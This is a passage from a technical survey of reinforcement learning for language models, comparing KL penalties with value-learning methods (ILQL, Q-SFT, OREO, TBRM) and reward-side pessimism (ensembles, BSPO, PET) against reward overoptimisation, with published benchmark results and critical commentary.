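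NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) used an α of 0.0001 to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 16,000 GPU hours. At that setting, even a KL of 1,000 would lower a reward between 0 and 1 by just 0.1, so the penalty barely affects the optimum. It can still affect training through the k3 estimator. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) gives the penalty's weight in a token's update as α(π_ref/π − 1), which is tiny for most tokens but reaches 1 when the reference makes a token about 10,000 times more likely than the policy does. This may be how such a small coefficient helped keep the model's output varied.

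*Scaling Up RL* argues that the case for dropping the KL penalty applies mainly to raw base models. Its own run started from a model that could already reason coherently, so there was good reason to keep the policy close to the reference model.

As training continues, the policy moves steadily away from a fixed reference, and the KL term grows until it cancels much of the learning signal. NVIDIA's team therefore replaced the reference with a recent copy of the policy whenever validation scores fell or stopped improving. After the first reset, scores rose again with the same data and settings. But each reset also cleared the optimiser's stored information about past gradients, and later resets often coincided with new data or changes to the reward, so the run does not isolate the effect of the new reference.

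Zhang and Ba update the reference continuously by setting its weights to a slow moving average of the policy's weights. On the search task, this change alone raised GRPO's average from 31.2% to 34.8%.

A moving reference can stabilise training, but it no longer keeps the policy close to the original model. If the policy loses an ability before a reset, the new reference lacks that ability too, and the penalty discourages the policy from recovering it.

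## Learning and penalising values with a language model

The KL penalty in RLHF needs only one log-ratio for each sampled token, whereas a critic learning Q-values has to estimate the return after every possible next token at every position in a response. The data usually contain only one of those tokens at each position. With one-step targets, each estimate is fitted to the next, so the reward at the end of the response reaches the early tokens through a long chain of estimates. Errors can build up along that chain, as they do in robot control.

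Pretraining also fits the task badly because it teaches a model to output likelihoods, while Q-learning needs action values (Hong, Dragan and Levine, 2024, *Q-SFT*). The usual solution is to add a value head, a new output layer that starts with random weights. The value head uses the model's internal representation of the text but ignores the token probabilities that pretraining produced.

Computing a maximum or a log-sum-exp over all actions is easier with a language model than in robotics. The vocabulary is finite, so a critic can compute either one exactly, without sampling.

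### ILQL, step by step

*Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning* (Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues, 2022) adapted implicit Q-learning to text. Implicit Q-learning computes its targets without evaluating any action that is missing from the dataset. The adapted method, ILQL, uses three copies of GPT-2 small. The first estimates the behaviour policy, after ordinary fine-tuning on the dataset. The second has two heads that each output a Q-value for every token in the vocabulary, and a third head that outputs a state value V(s). The third copy is a slow moving average of the second, and ILQL fits V using the smaller of this copy's two Q-value estimates.

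As in implicit Q-learning, the Q heads fit the target r + γV(s′), where s′ is now the text one token later. V(s) in turn fits the Q-values of recorded tokens, using an expectile loss with weight τ. When τ is above 0.5, this loss moves V(s) towards the value of the better recorded continuations.

The last part of the loss is the CQL penalty. For a recorded token a, it is

β ( log Σ exp Q(s, a′) − Q(s, a) ) = −β log( exp Q(s, a) / Σ exp Q(s, a′) ), summed over the vocabulary.

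This is the ordinary cross-entropy loss of a language model, with Q-values in place of logits (the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities). It takes no more computation than the loss in standard fine-tuning.

ILQL has no separate actor. To generate text, it adds the scaled advantage to the fine-tuned model's log-probabilities and renormalises:

π(a|s) ∝ π_b(a|s) exp( ( Q(s, a) − V(s) )/α ).

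This is the exponentially tilted policy that a KL penalty towards π_b would produce, so ILQL uses both remedies. The CQL term lowers Q-values outside the data, and the cloned model keeps the output close to the data. A user can change α without retraining.

The CQL term is useful even though the targets never use the values of unrecorded tokens, because decoding adds an advantage to every token in the vocabulary. Suppose the fine-tuned model gives an absurd token a probability of one in a million. At α = 0.125, a setting that Snell and colleagues tried, an error in that token's advantage of 0.125 × log 10⁶, or about 1.7, is enough to make it as likely as the model's most likely token. Cutting off the least likely tokens also worked in many cases, but the CQL term needed less tuning at generation time.

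Decoding from the penalised Q-values without the cloned model required careful tuning of β, probably because the cross-entropy term pulls exp(Q) towards the token frequencies in the data while the Bellman error pulls Q towards returns. When a separate model supplies the frequencies, Q no longer has to encode them. Snell and colleagues found that a small weight below 1 then usually worked, although the weights they chose ranged from 0.0001 to 1.

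### The experiments on GPT-2

These experiments are mainly of historical interest because of the model's size, but they separate several causes that later work tends to mix. The table compares ILQL with a one-step version (τ = 0.5, which makes V an average), fine-tuning on only the highest-reward data, and fine-tuning on all the data. Higher scores are better, with a maximum of zero on every task.

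| Method | Wordle | Dialogue, original reward | Dialogue, yes/no penalty | Dialogue, stricter penalty | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ILQL | −2.13 | −5.21 | −5.57 | −6.57 | 0.0 |
| One-step values | −2.23 | −5.14 | −5.91 | −7.63 | 0.0 |
| Filtered fine-tuning | −2.38 | −5.07 | −7.48 | −9.13 | −0.74 |
| Fine-tuning | −2.61 | −5.25 | −10.85 | −15.16 | −3.51 |

In Wordle, the player has six attempts to guess a five-letter word and loses a point for each wrong guess. The data came from about 215,000 games that people posted on Twitter, with the guessed words filled in afterwards to match the posted colours. In the dialogue task, the model asks questions about a hidden image and loses a point each turn until another model can identify the image well enough from the answers. The human dialogues were already nearly optimal for this reward, and no method did clearly better than the rest.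 The next two columns add a two-point penalty for any question answered with a plain "yes" or "no" or, in the stricter version, with any of a longer list of uninformative replies. The human data contain many such questions, and with these penalties ILQL clearly beat filtered fine-tuning.

Most of that gain came from having a value function at all. With the yes/no penalty, one-step values account for 1.57 points of the 1.91-point gain from filtered fine-tuning to ILQL. Repeated improvement added the other 0.34 points, and it added 1.06 points under the stricter penalty.

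#### Shared beginnings

Snell and colleagues built a Wordle dataset from three artificial players to isolate what repeated improvement adds. A strong player supplied 9% of the data. A second player copied the strong player's first two guesses and then kept repeating them, and a third played moderately well throughout. About five in six games with the strong opening go badly, so a one-step critic gives the opening a lower value than mediocre play. ILQL's critic gave the best actions the higher value more often than the one-step critic did, because its state values are biased towards the best recorded continuation.

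This benefit is narrower than in the robot mazes, where multi-step learning could join the end of one trajectory to the start of another. In text, the state is everything written so far, so two responses that have diverged never reach the same state again. Multi-step learning can still pick the best branch after a shared beginning, but it can join separate trajectories only if the network treats different histories as equivalent.

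#### Other critics on the same task

Snell and colleagues also tried a per-token version of CQL on the dialogue task with the yes/no penalty. It differed from ILQL only in its targets, which used the highest next Q-value in the whole vocabulary. It scored −7.32, barely better than filtered fine-tuning. ILQL also had the CQL term, so that term evidently did not make up for using unrecorded tokens in the targets.

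The KL value penalty that Jaques and colleagues used for dialogue scored −10.05. Training was unstable and often produced incomprehensible text, though Snell and colleagues suggest that more careful tuning might have helped. CHAI, an earlier method that applies CQL to whole utterances, matched ILQL's −5.57. But penalising whole utterances requires sampling alternatives to each recorded one. Generating these alternatives took more than 30 hours, and CHAI took 12.1 seconds per dialogue, compared with 5.1 for ILQL.

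The method of extracting the policy also mattered. When Snell and colleagues trained an actor by weighted cloning with ILQL's own critic, the best score was −5.96, and the standard deviation across settings rose from 0.46 to 2.82.

#### Noisy labels

The toxicity task used four million Reddit comments. An automatic filter assigned a reward of 0 to harmless replies, −5 to moderately toxic ones and −10 to highly toxic ones. To add noise, Snell and colleagues randomly relabelled the moderately toxic comments as harmless or highly toxic. The average reward of filtered fine-tuning then fell from −0.74 to −1.61, because it imitated moderately toxic comments that were now labelled harmless. ILQL and one-step values both stayed at 0, because a critic averages the labels of similar comments.

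A model can get a perfect score without giving good replies. An ILQL model trained to attract upvotes scored exactly −5.00 for toxicity on all 1,024 prompts, which would happen if it gave nearly the same reply every time. Smaller values of α reduced variety on the toxicity task. Human raters judged the output more diverse at α = 0.25 than at α = 0.03 in 282 of 289 comparisons.

### Q-SFT and values stored as probabilities

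Q-SFT, the method of Hong and colleagues, needs no value head. It assumes that returns lie between 0 and 1. For a recorded token with target value w, the loss gives weight w to that token and spreads the remaining 1 − w evenly over the rest of the vocabulary. The probability that minimises this loss is approximately

p(a|s) = w(s, a) π_b(a|s).

Dividing p by a cloned π_b recovers the value, so the target for the previous token is

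w = r + γ max p(a′|s′)/π_b(a′|s′), over all tokens a′.

Training therefore resembles supervised fine-tuning and starts from the pretrained probabilities. Hong and colleagues prove that, with exact backups, p(a|s) lies between π_b(a|s)Q*(s, a) and the optimal Q-value Q*(s, a) for all tokens except those with very low values. This makes the estimate pessimistic without a separate penalty, and the lower bound falls as a token becomes rarer.

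This pessimism can rank a worse token above a better one. Q-SFT generates text from π_b(a|s) exp( p(a|s)/α ), which uses p rather than the ratio p/π_b. Suppose a token that makes up 1% of the data is worth 1, and one that makes up 99% is worth 0.1. Their values of p are about 0.01 and 0.099, so the exponential factor is larger for the worse token. Using p/π_b would rank them correctly but would also magnify any error in the cloned model at rare tokens.

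Hong and colleagues compared Q-SFT with ILQL and with fine-tuning on all the data. ALFWorld is a simulated home where the model has to find, clean, heat or move objects. The ALFWorld row gives the average success rate over six types of task.

| Task | Fine-tuning | ILQL | Q-SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| Wordle | −3.81 | −2.08 | −2.11 |
| Twenty Questions | −17.3 | −14.2 | −13.1 |
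| ALFWorld | 13.7% | 9.5% | 22.0% |

ILQL helped in the two guessing games but scored below plain fine-tuning in chess and on four of the six types of household task in ALFWorld. The comparison leaves out filtered fine-tuning, so the results don't establish that Q-SFT beats it. Filtering would have been a natural baseline, since only 34% of the recorded ALFWorld attempts succeeded. In chess, every method scored below the 0.21 average of the games in the dataset.

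CQL did better on a robot task in which Hong and colleagues encoded actions as tokens for a transformer without pretraining. It picked up objects 78% of the time, compared with 44% for cloning and 94% for Q-SFT. ILQL's poor results in ALFWorld therefore don't show that value learning fails on tokens in general. Hong and colleagues attribute those results to the loss of pretrained knowledge. They support this explanation with an experiment that trained larger GPT-2 models on a tenth of the Twenty Questions data, in which Q-SFT's lead over ILQL grew with model size.

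### Reading the logits as soft Q-values

Other methods avoid a new head by finding Q-values in the logits that a language model already has. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, derived this reading from the soft Bellman equation. With the reference's log-probability counted as part of the reward, and no discount, the equation is

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + α log π_ref(a|s) + V(s′), where V(s) = α log Σ exp( Q(s, a)/α ).

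The optimal policy is then exp( (Q(s, a) − V(s))/α ). A language model calculates its probabilities from its logits in the same way, so α times the logits can serve as Q-values. Rafailov and colleagues prove that each reward function corresponds to exactly one set of optimal Q-values, which means every language model is optimal for some reward.

The result does not guarantee that this reward is one that anybody wants. The policy also does not determine the Q-values. Logits of 2 and 0 give two tokens the same probabilities as logits of 5 and 3 (88% and 12%), but at α = 1, V(s) is 2.13 in the first case and 5.13 in the second. Fine-tuning therefore has to fit the values to real returns.

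DPO does this only in part. Rearranging the equations gives

α log( π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s) ) = r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s).

The log-ratio at a token is therefore the token's advantage, although DPO's training data compare only complete responses. Rafailov and colleagues changed a salary and a job title in a summary of a forum post. A 2.8-billion-parameter model trained with DPO assigned distinctly different scores to the false details and similar scores to most other tokens. They looked at only a few such examples.

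The equation also links value-guided decoding to beam search, which extends several partial responses in parallel and keeps the most probable ones. Under an optimal policy, the most probable continuation also has the highest sum of rewards, reference log-probabilities and final state value. In the summarisation test, five beams raised the win rate by 10 to 15% over a single beam. With more beams, the summaries became very long and the win rate fell, which Rafailov and colleagues interpret as overoptimisation of the learned reward.

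Some systems steer a base model with the ratio of a small tuned model's probabilities to those of its untuned version. This ratio is an advantage by the same equation, so these systems use nearly the same decoding rule as ILQL but don't train a critic.

### OREO and a separate value network

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for LLM Multi-Step Reasoning*, argue that a model's own probabilities make a poor critic. Their method, OREO, trains a value network alongside the policy. When the reward R comes only at the end of a response, the soft Bellman equation requires, at every position t,

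V(s_t) = R − α Σ log( π(a_i|s_i)/π_ref(a_i|s_i) ), summed over tokens i from t to the end.

OREO trains its value network to minimise the squared gap between the two sides of the equation. The policy is trained to minimise the same gap by changing only the log-ratio at token t, and its loss also includes a KL term for stability. The targets use the actual final reward, not an estimate of the next state's value, so the feedback loop that inflates Q-values cannot start. OREO also has no term that lowers the values of unrecorded tokens.

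DPO uses this equation only at the first position and needs pairs of responses, whereas OREO can learn from single attempts marked right or wrong. The table compares the methods on school mathematics (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH) and ALFWorld. "Filtered" means fine-tuning on the successful attempts.

| Task and model | Fine-tuning | Filtered | DPO | OREO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen 1.5B | 73.5 | 74.9 | 74.4 | 77.3 |
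| MATH, Qwen 1.5B | 47.5 | 50.3 | 49.2 | 52.5 |
| GSM8K, DeepSeekMath 7B | 82.9 | 83.6 | 82.4 | 85.9 |
| MATH, DeepSeekMath 7B | 46.8 | 47.2 | 47.2 | 49.2 |
| ALFWorld, familiar rooms | 62.9 | 79.3 | 64.3 | 80.7 |
| ALFWorld, new rooms | 67.2 | 68.7 | 69.4 | 79.1 |

In mathematics, OREO beat filtered fine-tuning by about two points each time. It completed two more of the 140 tasks in the familiar rooms and 14 more of the 134 in the new rooms. Wang and colleagues attribute this to learning from failed attempts, which filtering discards. When they repeatedly collected new data and retrained, filtered fine-tuning had begun to level off by the third round, while OREO kept improving.

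The value network can also guide generation. Keeping the seven highest-valued partial solutions at each reasoning step raised accuracy on a subset of MATH by a relative 17.9% over greedy decoding, but required much more computation. In one example, a wrong sum lowered the network's value from 0.82 to 0.39, while the advantage implied by the policy's log-ratios hardly changed. Wang and colleagues suggest that this happens because the policy computes all its token scores from one internal summary of the text so far, whereas the value network takes the text with the new step included as input. Their evidence for this explanation consists of case studies.

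### One residual for the whole response

Trajectory Bellman residual minimisation (TBRM) drops the extra network again. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization*, start from a loss that squares the gap in the soft Bellman equation at each token. Such a loss gets little information from a reward that comes only at the end, so they add up the gaps over the response and square the total. Most terms cancel, leaving

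L = E[ ( log Σ exp(first-token logits) + log( π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) − R(x, y)/α )² ].

Only the logits of the first token still act as Q-values. Their log-sum-exp estimates log Z(x), and later tokens enter the loss only through their probabilities. The loss therefore enforces the condition from the previous section that the KL-penalised reward is the same for every response to a prompt. Cao and colleagues prove that policy gradient with a KL penalty and a group-average baseline is equivalent to this type of objective. Here, learning values and penalising the policy differ mostly in how the objective is derived.

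*Bellman-Consistent Trajectory RL for LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* (2026), which builds on TBRM, gives another reason to avoid token-by-token losses: the gradient of a squared Bellman error is biased unless the algorithm has two independent samples of the next state. This bias disappears in plain text, where the next state is certain and the sum over the vocabulary is exact, but it matters when a user or an outside tool replies unpredictably.

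Yuan and colleagues trained two Qwen models on about 17,400 mathematics problems. The table gives average accuracy over six benchmarks. PPO is a policy-gradient algorithm with a learned critic.

| Method | Responses per prompt | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 23.8% | 25.8% |
| PPO | 1 | 32.9% | 41.9% |
| TBRM | 1 | 33.8% | 42.9% |
| GRPO | 4 | 34.6% | 44.1% |
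| TBRM | 4 | 35.3% | 45.4% |

TBRM leads by about one point at each number of responses per prompt, but its efficiency is a stronger argument for it. With one response per prompt, it trained the larger model 1.3 times as fast as PPO and used a third less memory. It was also 3.1 times as fast as GRPO with four responses per prompt.

However, the policy generated new responses at every step, so the experiment doesn't test learning from a fixed dataset. It also used an α of 0.002, at which a reward of 1 enters the loss as 500. If the reference solves a problem one time in ten, a wrong answer's log-ratio at the optimum would be about −498. Training presumably stops long before reaching that value, so the good scores are little evidence about the optimum that the theory describes.

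The theory does cover fixed data. Yuan and colleagues prove that the loss in performance depends on how well the data cover each state and action. They present this as avoiding the product of ratios over a whole response, but for plain text it doesn't, because the state at the last token contains all the earlier tokens and so its coverage ratio is that same product. In the earlier example of a 1,000-token response, the coefficient would still be at least 21,000. The theorem helps more in environments where different paths can lead to the same state.

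### Why policy gradients remain more common

Learned values had the largest advantage over filtered fine-tuning when the data scored poorly on the chosen reward, when the labels were noisy, or when failures contained information that successes did not. They added little when the data were already close to optimal. One-step values were often nearly as good as multi-step ones, so a multi-step critic is worth using mainly when good continuations are rare after a common beginning.

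Learning Q-values with a language model takes considerable computation, even in favourable cases. ILQL took about twice as long to train as supervised fine-tuning and ran two transformers to generate text. Hong and colleagues cite evaluations in which supervised methods often outperformed Q-learning on language tasks.

Yuan and colleagues wrote in 2025 that policy-based methods dominated training for reasoning and that value-based methods remained largely unexplored. They suspect that developers doubted whether repeated bootstrapping would be stable at that scale. In 2026, Cao and colleagues likewise described policy gradient as widely adopted and said that a critic adds substantial overhead. Zhang added the same year that a critic has to keep up with a constantly changing policy.

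A critic is also less useful when a program can check answers, because each new response soon receives its actual return. Sparse rewards can be made denser in other ways. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) trains logits directly as Q-values on a path-finding task and adds a penalty for each step between unconnected points.

Newer methods keep the value equations but avoid learning a value for every token. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes A*-PO, which estimates the optimal value function offline and then fits the policy by regression on one new response per prompt. Zhang's method aims at a policy defined by the advantage of every token but uses only final rewards, since the final reward of a response is an unbiased sample of the Q-value of each token in it. The method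 subtracts from each token's gradient its average under the policy that generated the text, so any baseline that depends only on the state cancels on average. The calculation remains valid when tools return random results, so it also applies to agents whose episodes are too long and expensive to repeat several times per prompt.

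## How the two compare on the same language model

In RLHF, the extrapolation error is in the learned reward, so the counterpart of a critic penalty lowers the reward, or the values computed from it, for responses that the reward model is likely to score incorrectly. Researchers have compared such penalties with a KL penalty on the same model and task, mostly using a gold reward model in place of human judges.

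### Reward ensembles

A reward model gives each response a single score and doesn't indicate how reliable that score is. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) describes two actions with almost equal estimated rewards, where the slightly higher estimate is much less certain. RLHF and DPO both favour the action with the higher estimate, because they treat the estimates as exact. A KL penalty doesn't help if the reference policy takes both actions equally often.

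Disagreement among several reward models can be used to measure uncertainty, as it can with critics. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same comparisons with different random seeds. They combined the five scores by taking the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a multiple of the variance. The policy was a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters, and most of the reward models had 44 million. In the noisier version of the experiment, they mislabelled a quarter of the comparisons to imitate disagreement between people.

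Without a KL penalty, the two pessimistic ensemble rules reduced overoptimisation during PPO training but did not end it. With a small KL penalty (α = 0.01), they prevented it without noticeably lowering the gold reward. PPO with a single reward model needed a penalty twenty times as large (α = 0.2) to prevent it, and the final gold reward was much lower.

The ensembles did better when the policy was the best of n samples from the initial model. In that setting, the pessimistic rules showed no overoptimisation even at n = 12,500. This is likely because best-of-n sampling stays closer to the initial model. Its KL divergence is about log n − (n − 1)/n, or 8.4 at that n, while some PPO runs went beyond 150. Five models that learned from the same comparisons are more likely to share a mistake far from the training data.

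Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, connect the three rules. If p is a distribution over the possible rewards of a response, such as the five scores, the pessimistic reward that belongs with a KL coefficient α is

−α log E_p[ exp(−r/α) ].

For large α the formula gives the average, and for small α it gives the lowest score. In between, it gives roughly the average minus the variance divided by 2α. If four models score a response at 1 and a fifth at 6, the average is 2 and the variance is 4. The formula then gives 1.82 at α = 10, 1.22 at α = 1 and 1.02 at α = 0.1. The variance approximation fails at α = 1, where it gives 0, which is below every model's score. So a variance penalty with a large weight can be more pessimistic than taking the lowest score. At the α of 0.01 that worked for Coste and colleagues, the formula gives practically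 the lowest score.

Other methods try to avoid using several reward models. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) notes that ensembles add memory and computation even when each member is only a small adapter, and proposes estimating uncertainty from a single trained reward model. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) trains one model to predict a distribution of rewards for each response, then subtracts an uncertainty penalty based on those distributions. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) penalises responses whose internal features in the reward model are unusual compared with those of the fine-tuned model's outputs. This penalty acts on the reward, but like a KL penalty, it measures distance from the fine-tuned model.

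### Behavior-Supported Policy Optimization

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces behavior-supported policy optimization (BSPO). BSPO directly estimates which responses the reward model's training data cover, rather than relying on disagreement within an ensemble, and lowers the value of all other responses.

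Developers usually build a reward model by replacing a language model's next-token output with a score. BSPO keeps both outputs and adds a small cloning term to the reward model's training loss. The next-token output then estimates π_b, here the distribution of tokens in the reward model's training data. A token counts as supported if this estimate exceeds a threshold of 0.0001. The critic's target becomes

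- r(s, a) + γ E[ Q(s′, a′) ], the ordinary target, if the data support token a
- Q_min, the lowest possible return, if they do not.

In practice, the critic learns state values instead of Q-values. Its target is −15 for the state that follows an unsupported token. PPO uses this critic to train the policy.

CQL and KL penalties both grow steadily as an action becomes rarer. BSPO instead applies no penalty above the threshold and the full penalty below it. Dai and colleagues prove that if a policy takes only supported tokens, its Q-values for those tokens equal the ordinary Q-values. They also prove that repeated exact updates improve the policy until it is the best one the data support. Both proofs assume exact values and an exact π_b.

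In the pseudo-code, lowering a value from 0 to −15 can reduce an unsupported token's advantage by much less than 15. PPO's advantage estimate blends one-step and multi-step returns through a setting λ. Without discounting, the lowered value enters the token's advantage with weight 1 as the value of the next state and weight −λ as the baseline for the next token, for a net weight of 1 − λ. At λ = 0.95, the setting in Coste and colleagues' experiments, the advantage falls by only 0.75. At λ = 1, it does not change.

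#### Does support predict the reward model's errors?

Dai and colleagues paired each response that PPO generated during training with one from the initial model, and checked whether the reward model and the gold model scored the same response higher. The two models agreed on 75.9% of pairs when the data supported every token in the PPO response, and on 58.1% when at least one token was unsupported, compared with 50% expected by chance. The rates were 72% and 62% in one repeat, and 75% and 59% in another.

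A lack of support is therefore a useful warning sign of errors, but it may not cause them. Unsupported responses become more common late in training, when the policy has also changed in other ways.

#### The comparison with KL

The main experiment trained Alpaca-7B with reward models of 0.8, 1.1 and 2.7 billion parameters. An 8-billion-parameter gold model had labelled the 30,000 comparisons behind them. BSPO had five competitors:

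- PPO with no penalty
- PPO with a KL penalty
- a constrained version of PPO that holds the learned reward near a threshold
- an ensemble of four reward models, using the lowest score
- the same kind of ensemble, using the average minus a multiple of the variance.

Most of the competing methods overoptimised, while BSPO's gold reward kept rising and finished highest with all three reward models. Dai and colleagues also ran the KL penalty at several strengths, and gold reward under the penalty began to fall at KL distances where BSPO's was still rising. The number of unsupported tokens per response stayed low under BSPO and climbed sharply in the runs that overoptimised. Dai and colleagues present these results as curves, so the size of BSPO's advantage is hard to state exactly.

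A smaller test used GPT-4o as the judge instead of the gold model. The table shows how often GPT-4o chose the trained model's response over the initial model's.

| Method | After 79 steps | After 158 steps |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, no penalty | 50.8% | 46.8% |
| Ensemble, lowest score | 53.2% | 51.8% |
| BSPO | 57.5% | 61.5% |

This test has no KL-penalised run, so the evidence that BSPO beats a KL penalty comes only from gold reward models. DPO, which has a KL penalty built in, won 26% of its comparisons with BSPO. But DPO never generates new responses during training, and that difference may have affected the result more than the penalty did.

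BSPO may also not be a pure alternative to a KL penalty. Its pseudo-code keeps one in the reward because Dai and colleagues regard the two as compatible, but they list no coefficient for it in their settings.

#### A less favourable result

In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) included BSPO in a benchmark with a smaller policy, a Qwen model with half a billion parameters. None of the runs had a KL penalty. The table shows each method's highest gold reward, measured as the improvement over the initial model and averaged over five seeds.

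| Method | Peak gold reward | KL at the peak |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.20 | 27 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 39 |
| Ensemble, average minus variance | 1.00 | 36 |
| BSPO | 0.96 | 42 |
| Worst-case value | 0.79 | 33 |
| Worst-case regret | 1.43 | 32 |

Here BSPO and the ensemble did worse than PPO with no protection, partly because the methods were compared by their peak scores. Using the peak score is like stopping training at the best moment, which avoids most of the harm that pessimism is meant to prevent.

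The source of the reward data may also matter. Wang and colleagues trained their reward model on responses from the policy's own generation pipeline, so the supported region was probably close to the initial policy. Dai and colleagues used UltraFeedback, a collection of responses from many models, which probably includes many responses that Alpaca-7B would rarely generate. BSPO can improve most on a KL penalty when the data extend well beyond the reference policy's usual responses. The implementations must also have differed, since the later benchmark used a DeBERTa reward model, which has no next-token output to reuse.

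The last two rows of the table show that the form of pessimism matters. Let r(y) be the learned reward of response y, π(y) the probability the policy gives it, and δ the size of the error to guard against. The worst-case-value method subtracts δ times the probability of the policy's most likely response, whatever that response's learned reward. The worst-case-regret method instead subtracts the largest value of r(y) − δπ(y) over all responses. A policy can reduce this term by giving more probability to a high-reward response that had little, so the method still uses the reward model's ranking. Wang and colleagues prove that if the ranking is right and only the scale is wrong, the regret method achieves at least as much true reward as the value method.

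Their best version increases δ as the policy's KL divergence from the initial model grows, so it uses KL to judge how far to trust the reward rather than as a penalty. All the methods' scores were closer when the reward model agreed with the gold model on 95% of comparisons instead of 86%, because there was less error to guard against.

### Training on a pessimistic reward without KL

Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, asked whether a sufficiently cautious reward model makes the KL penalty unnecessary. Their method, PET, takes an ordinary reward model and trains it further. For each prompt x, it draws n responses from a fine-tuned base model and picks y_best, the one that the reward model scores highest. It then minimises

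E[ r(x, y_best) − r(x, y_ref) ] + β × (prediction loss on the recorded comparisons),

where y_ref is a response from the reference policy.

The first part resembles CQL. It lowers the scores of responses that the reward model currently scores highly and raises the score of an ordinary response. The second part stops the reward model from becoming so pessimistic that it no longer predicts people's choices.

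Xu and colleagues trained billion-parameter Pythia models to summarise forum posts, with n = 64. They then ran PPO on the ordinary and the pessimistic reward, each with and without a KL penalty. They used a larger language model to judge the summaries against human-written ones.

| Reward model | KL penalty | Win rate | KL from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | 40.2% | 9.2 |
| Ordinary | No | 7.2% | 192.6 |
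| Pessimistic | Yes | 36.0% | 11.6 |
| Pessimistic | No | 40.8% | 114.0 |

Pessimism raised the win rate without a KL penalty from 7.2% to 40.8%, making the KL penalty unnecessary. The ordinary reward with a KL penalty was only 0.6 points behind, so pessimism did not produce a clearly better policy. Using both penalties gave a worse result than using either alone. Coste and colleagues, by contrast, found that an ensemble works best with some KL penalty, but their coefficient was very small, and a weaker KL penalty might have helped here too.

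In the same test, DPO scored 38.8% and χPO, the variant with an added χ² penalty, scored 39.2%, so the choice between these penalties hardly mattered at these settings. PET's lead was larger on a second task, continuing film reviews in a positive tone, where it reached 98.3% positive sentiment, compared with 95.0% for DPO and 91.8% for PPO with a KL penalty.

PET's theoretical guarantee covers only best-of-n policies, and only when the data cover them well. With 64 samples, such a policy has a KL of about 3.2 from the base model, while the PPO policy trained without a KL penalty ended at 114. The reward model's extra training did not require it to give lower scores to responses that far from the base model. The PPO policy still performed well, which shows that the reward model's pessimism extended beyond the policies covered by the guarantee, at least on this task.

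### What each penalty protects

*Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (2024) uses a KL penalty to preserve what the model learned in supervised fine-tuning and a separate uncertainty penalty to guard against the limits of the reward model.

The two penalties lead to different policies when the reward is right but incomplete. Suppose the reference policy writes formally 70% of the time and informally 30%, and the reward model scores the informal style 1.01 and the formal style 1.00. With a KL penalty at α = 0.1, the best policy writes informally 32% of the time. If every reward model in an ensemble agrees on these scores and there is no KL penalty, the best policy always writes informally. The same is true of BSPO if its data support both styles. In Dai and colleagues' proof, each update puts all the probability on the highest-valued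 supported token, so the policy in the theory gives one fixed response to each prompt. Real training stops well short of that, but the value penalty itself does not preserve variety.

BSPO partly protects fluency because it discourages tokens that are implausible in the reward data. An ensemble or a pessimistic reward model does so only if its scores depend on fluency. For example, PET's 98.3% result on film reviews measures only sentiment, so it would not fall if the writing became repetitive.

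The evidence on forgetting comes mostly from studies with no value-side penalty. Poyarkov and colleagues describe earlier work on Video PreTraining, where removing a KL penalty made training collapse after some initial progress, which the researchers on that project attributed to the loss of earlier skills. Poyarkov and colleagues also cite a 2025 study in which training only small adapters preserved much of a vision-language model's ability while it learned to control a robot. Developers who drop the reference model from reasoning runs therefore have another way to limit forgetting.

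Algorithms measure the KL divergence on the training prompts, so a model trained only on mathematics is not directly penalized for becoming worse at translation. The penalty can still help preserve translation ability, because the same weights produce both kinds of text, but it does not guarantee that unrelated abilities survive.

The comparisons above of KL with reward-side and value-side penalties measure how well policies perform the task that the reward describes. They do not measure how much ability or variety the policies lost elsewhere, so the argument that KL limits those losses depends on the KL formula and on separate studies.

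### Costs and conditions for failure

The costs in the table follow from how each algorithm works. They are not timings on common hardware. The last column is partly inference.

| Method | What it adds | Main settings | When it is likely to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | A frozen reference model and one forward pass per response | α | The reference is weak, or good answers are rare under it |
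| Reward ensemble | Four or five reward models to train and run | Weight on the variance (none for the lowest score) | All members make the same error |
| BSPO | A next-token output on the reward model, and a critic | Support threshold and lowest value | A good answer needs an unsupported token |
| PET | Extra reward training, with 64 samples per prompt | n and β | The policy moves far beyond the sampled responses |

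Whether an ensemble requires more computing resources than a reference model depends on the ensemble's size. In Coste and colleagues' main experiments, five reward models of 44 million parameters each were together about a sixth of the policy's size, while a reference model would be the same size as the policy. Five of their largest reward models, at 1.3 billion parameters each, would together be more than four times the policy's size.

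Dai and colleagues describe BSPO's overhead as negligible compared with ordinary PPO, which already has a critic. A developer who uses GRPO would have to add a critic. PET does most of its computation in a separate stage, after which policy training needs neither a reference model nor an ensemble. A KL penalty still requires an extra forward pass through the reference model, but storing that model can take little extra memory if the developer trains only adapters, because the policy and the reference can share the same frozen base model.

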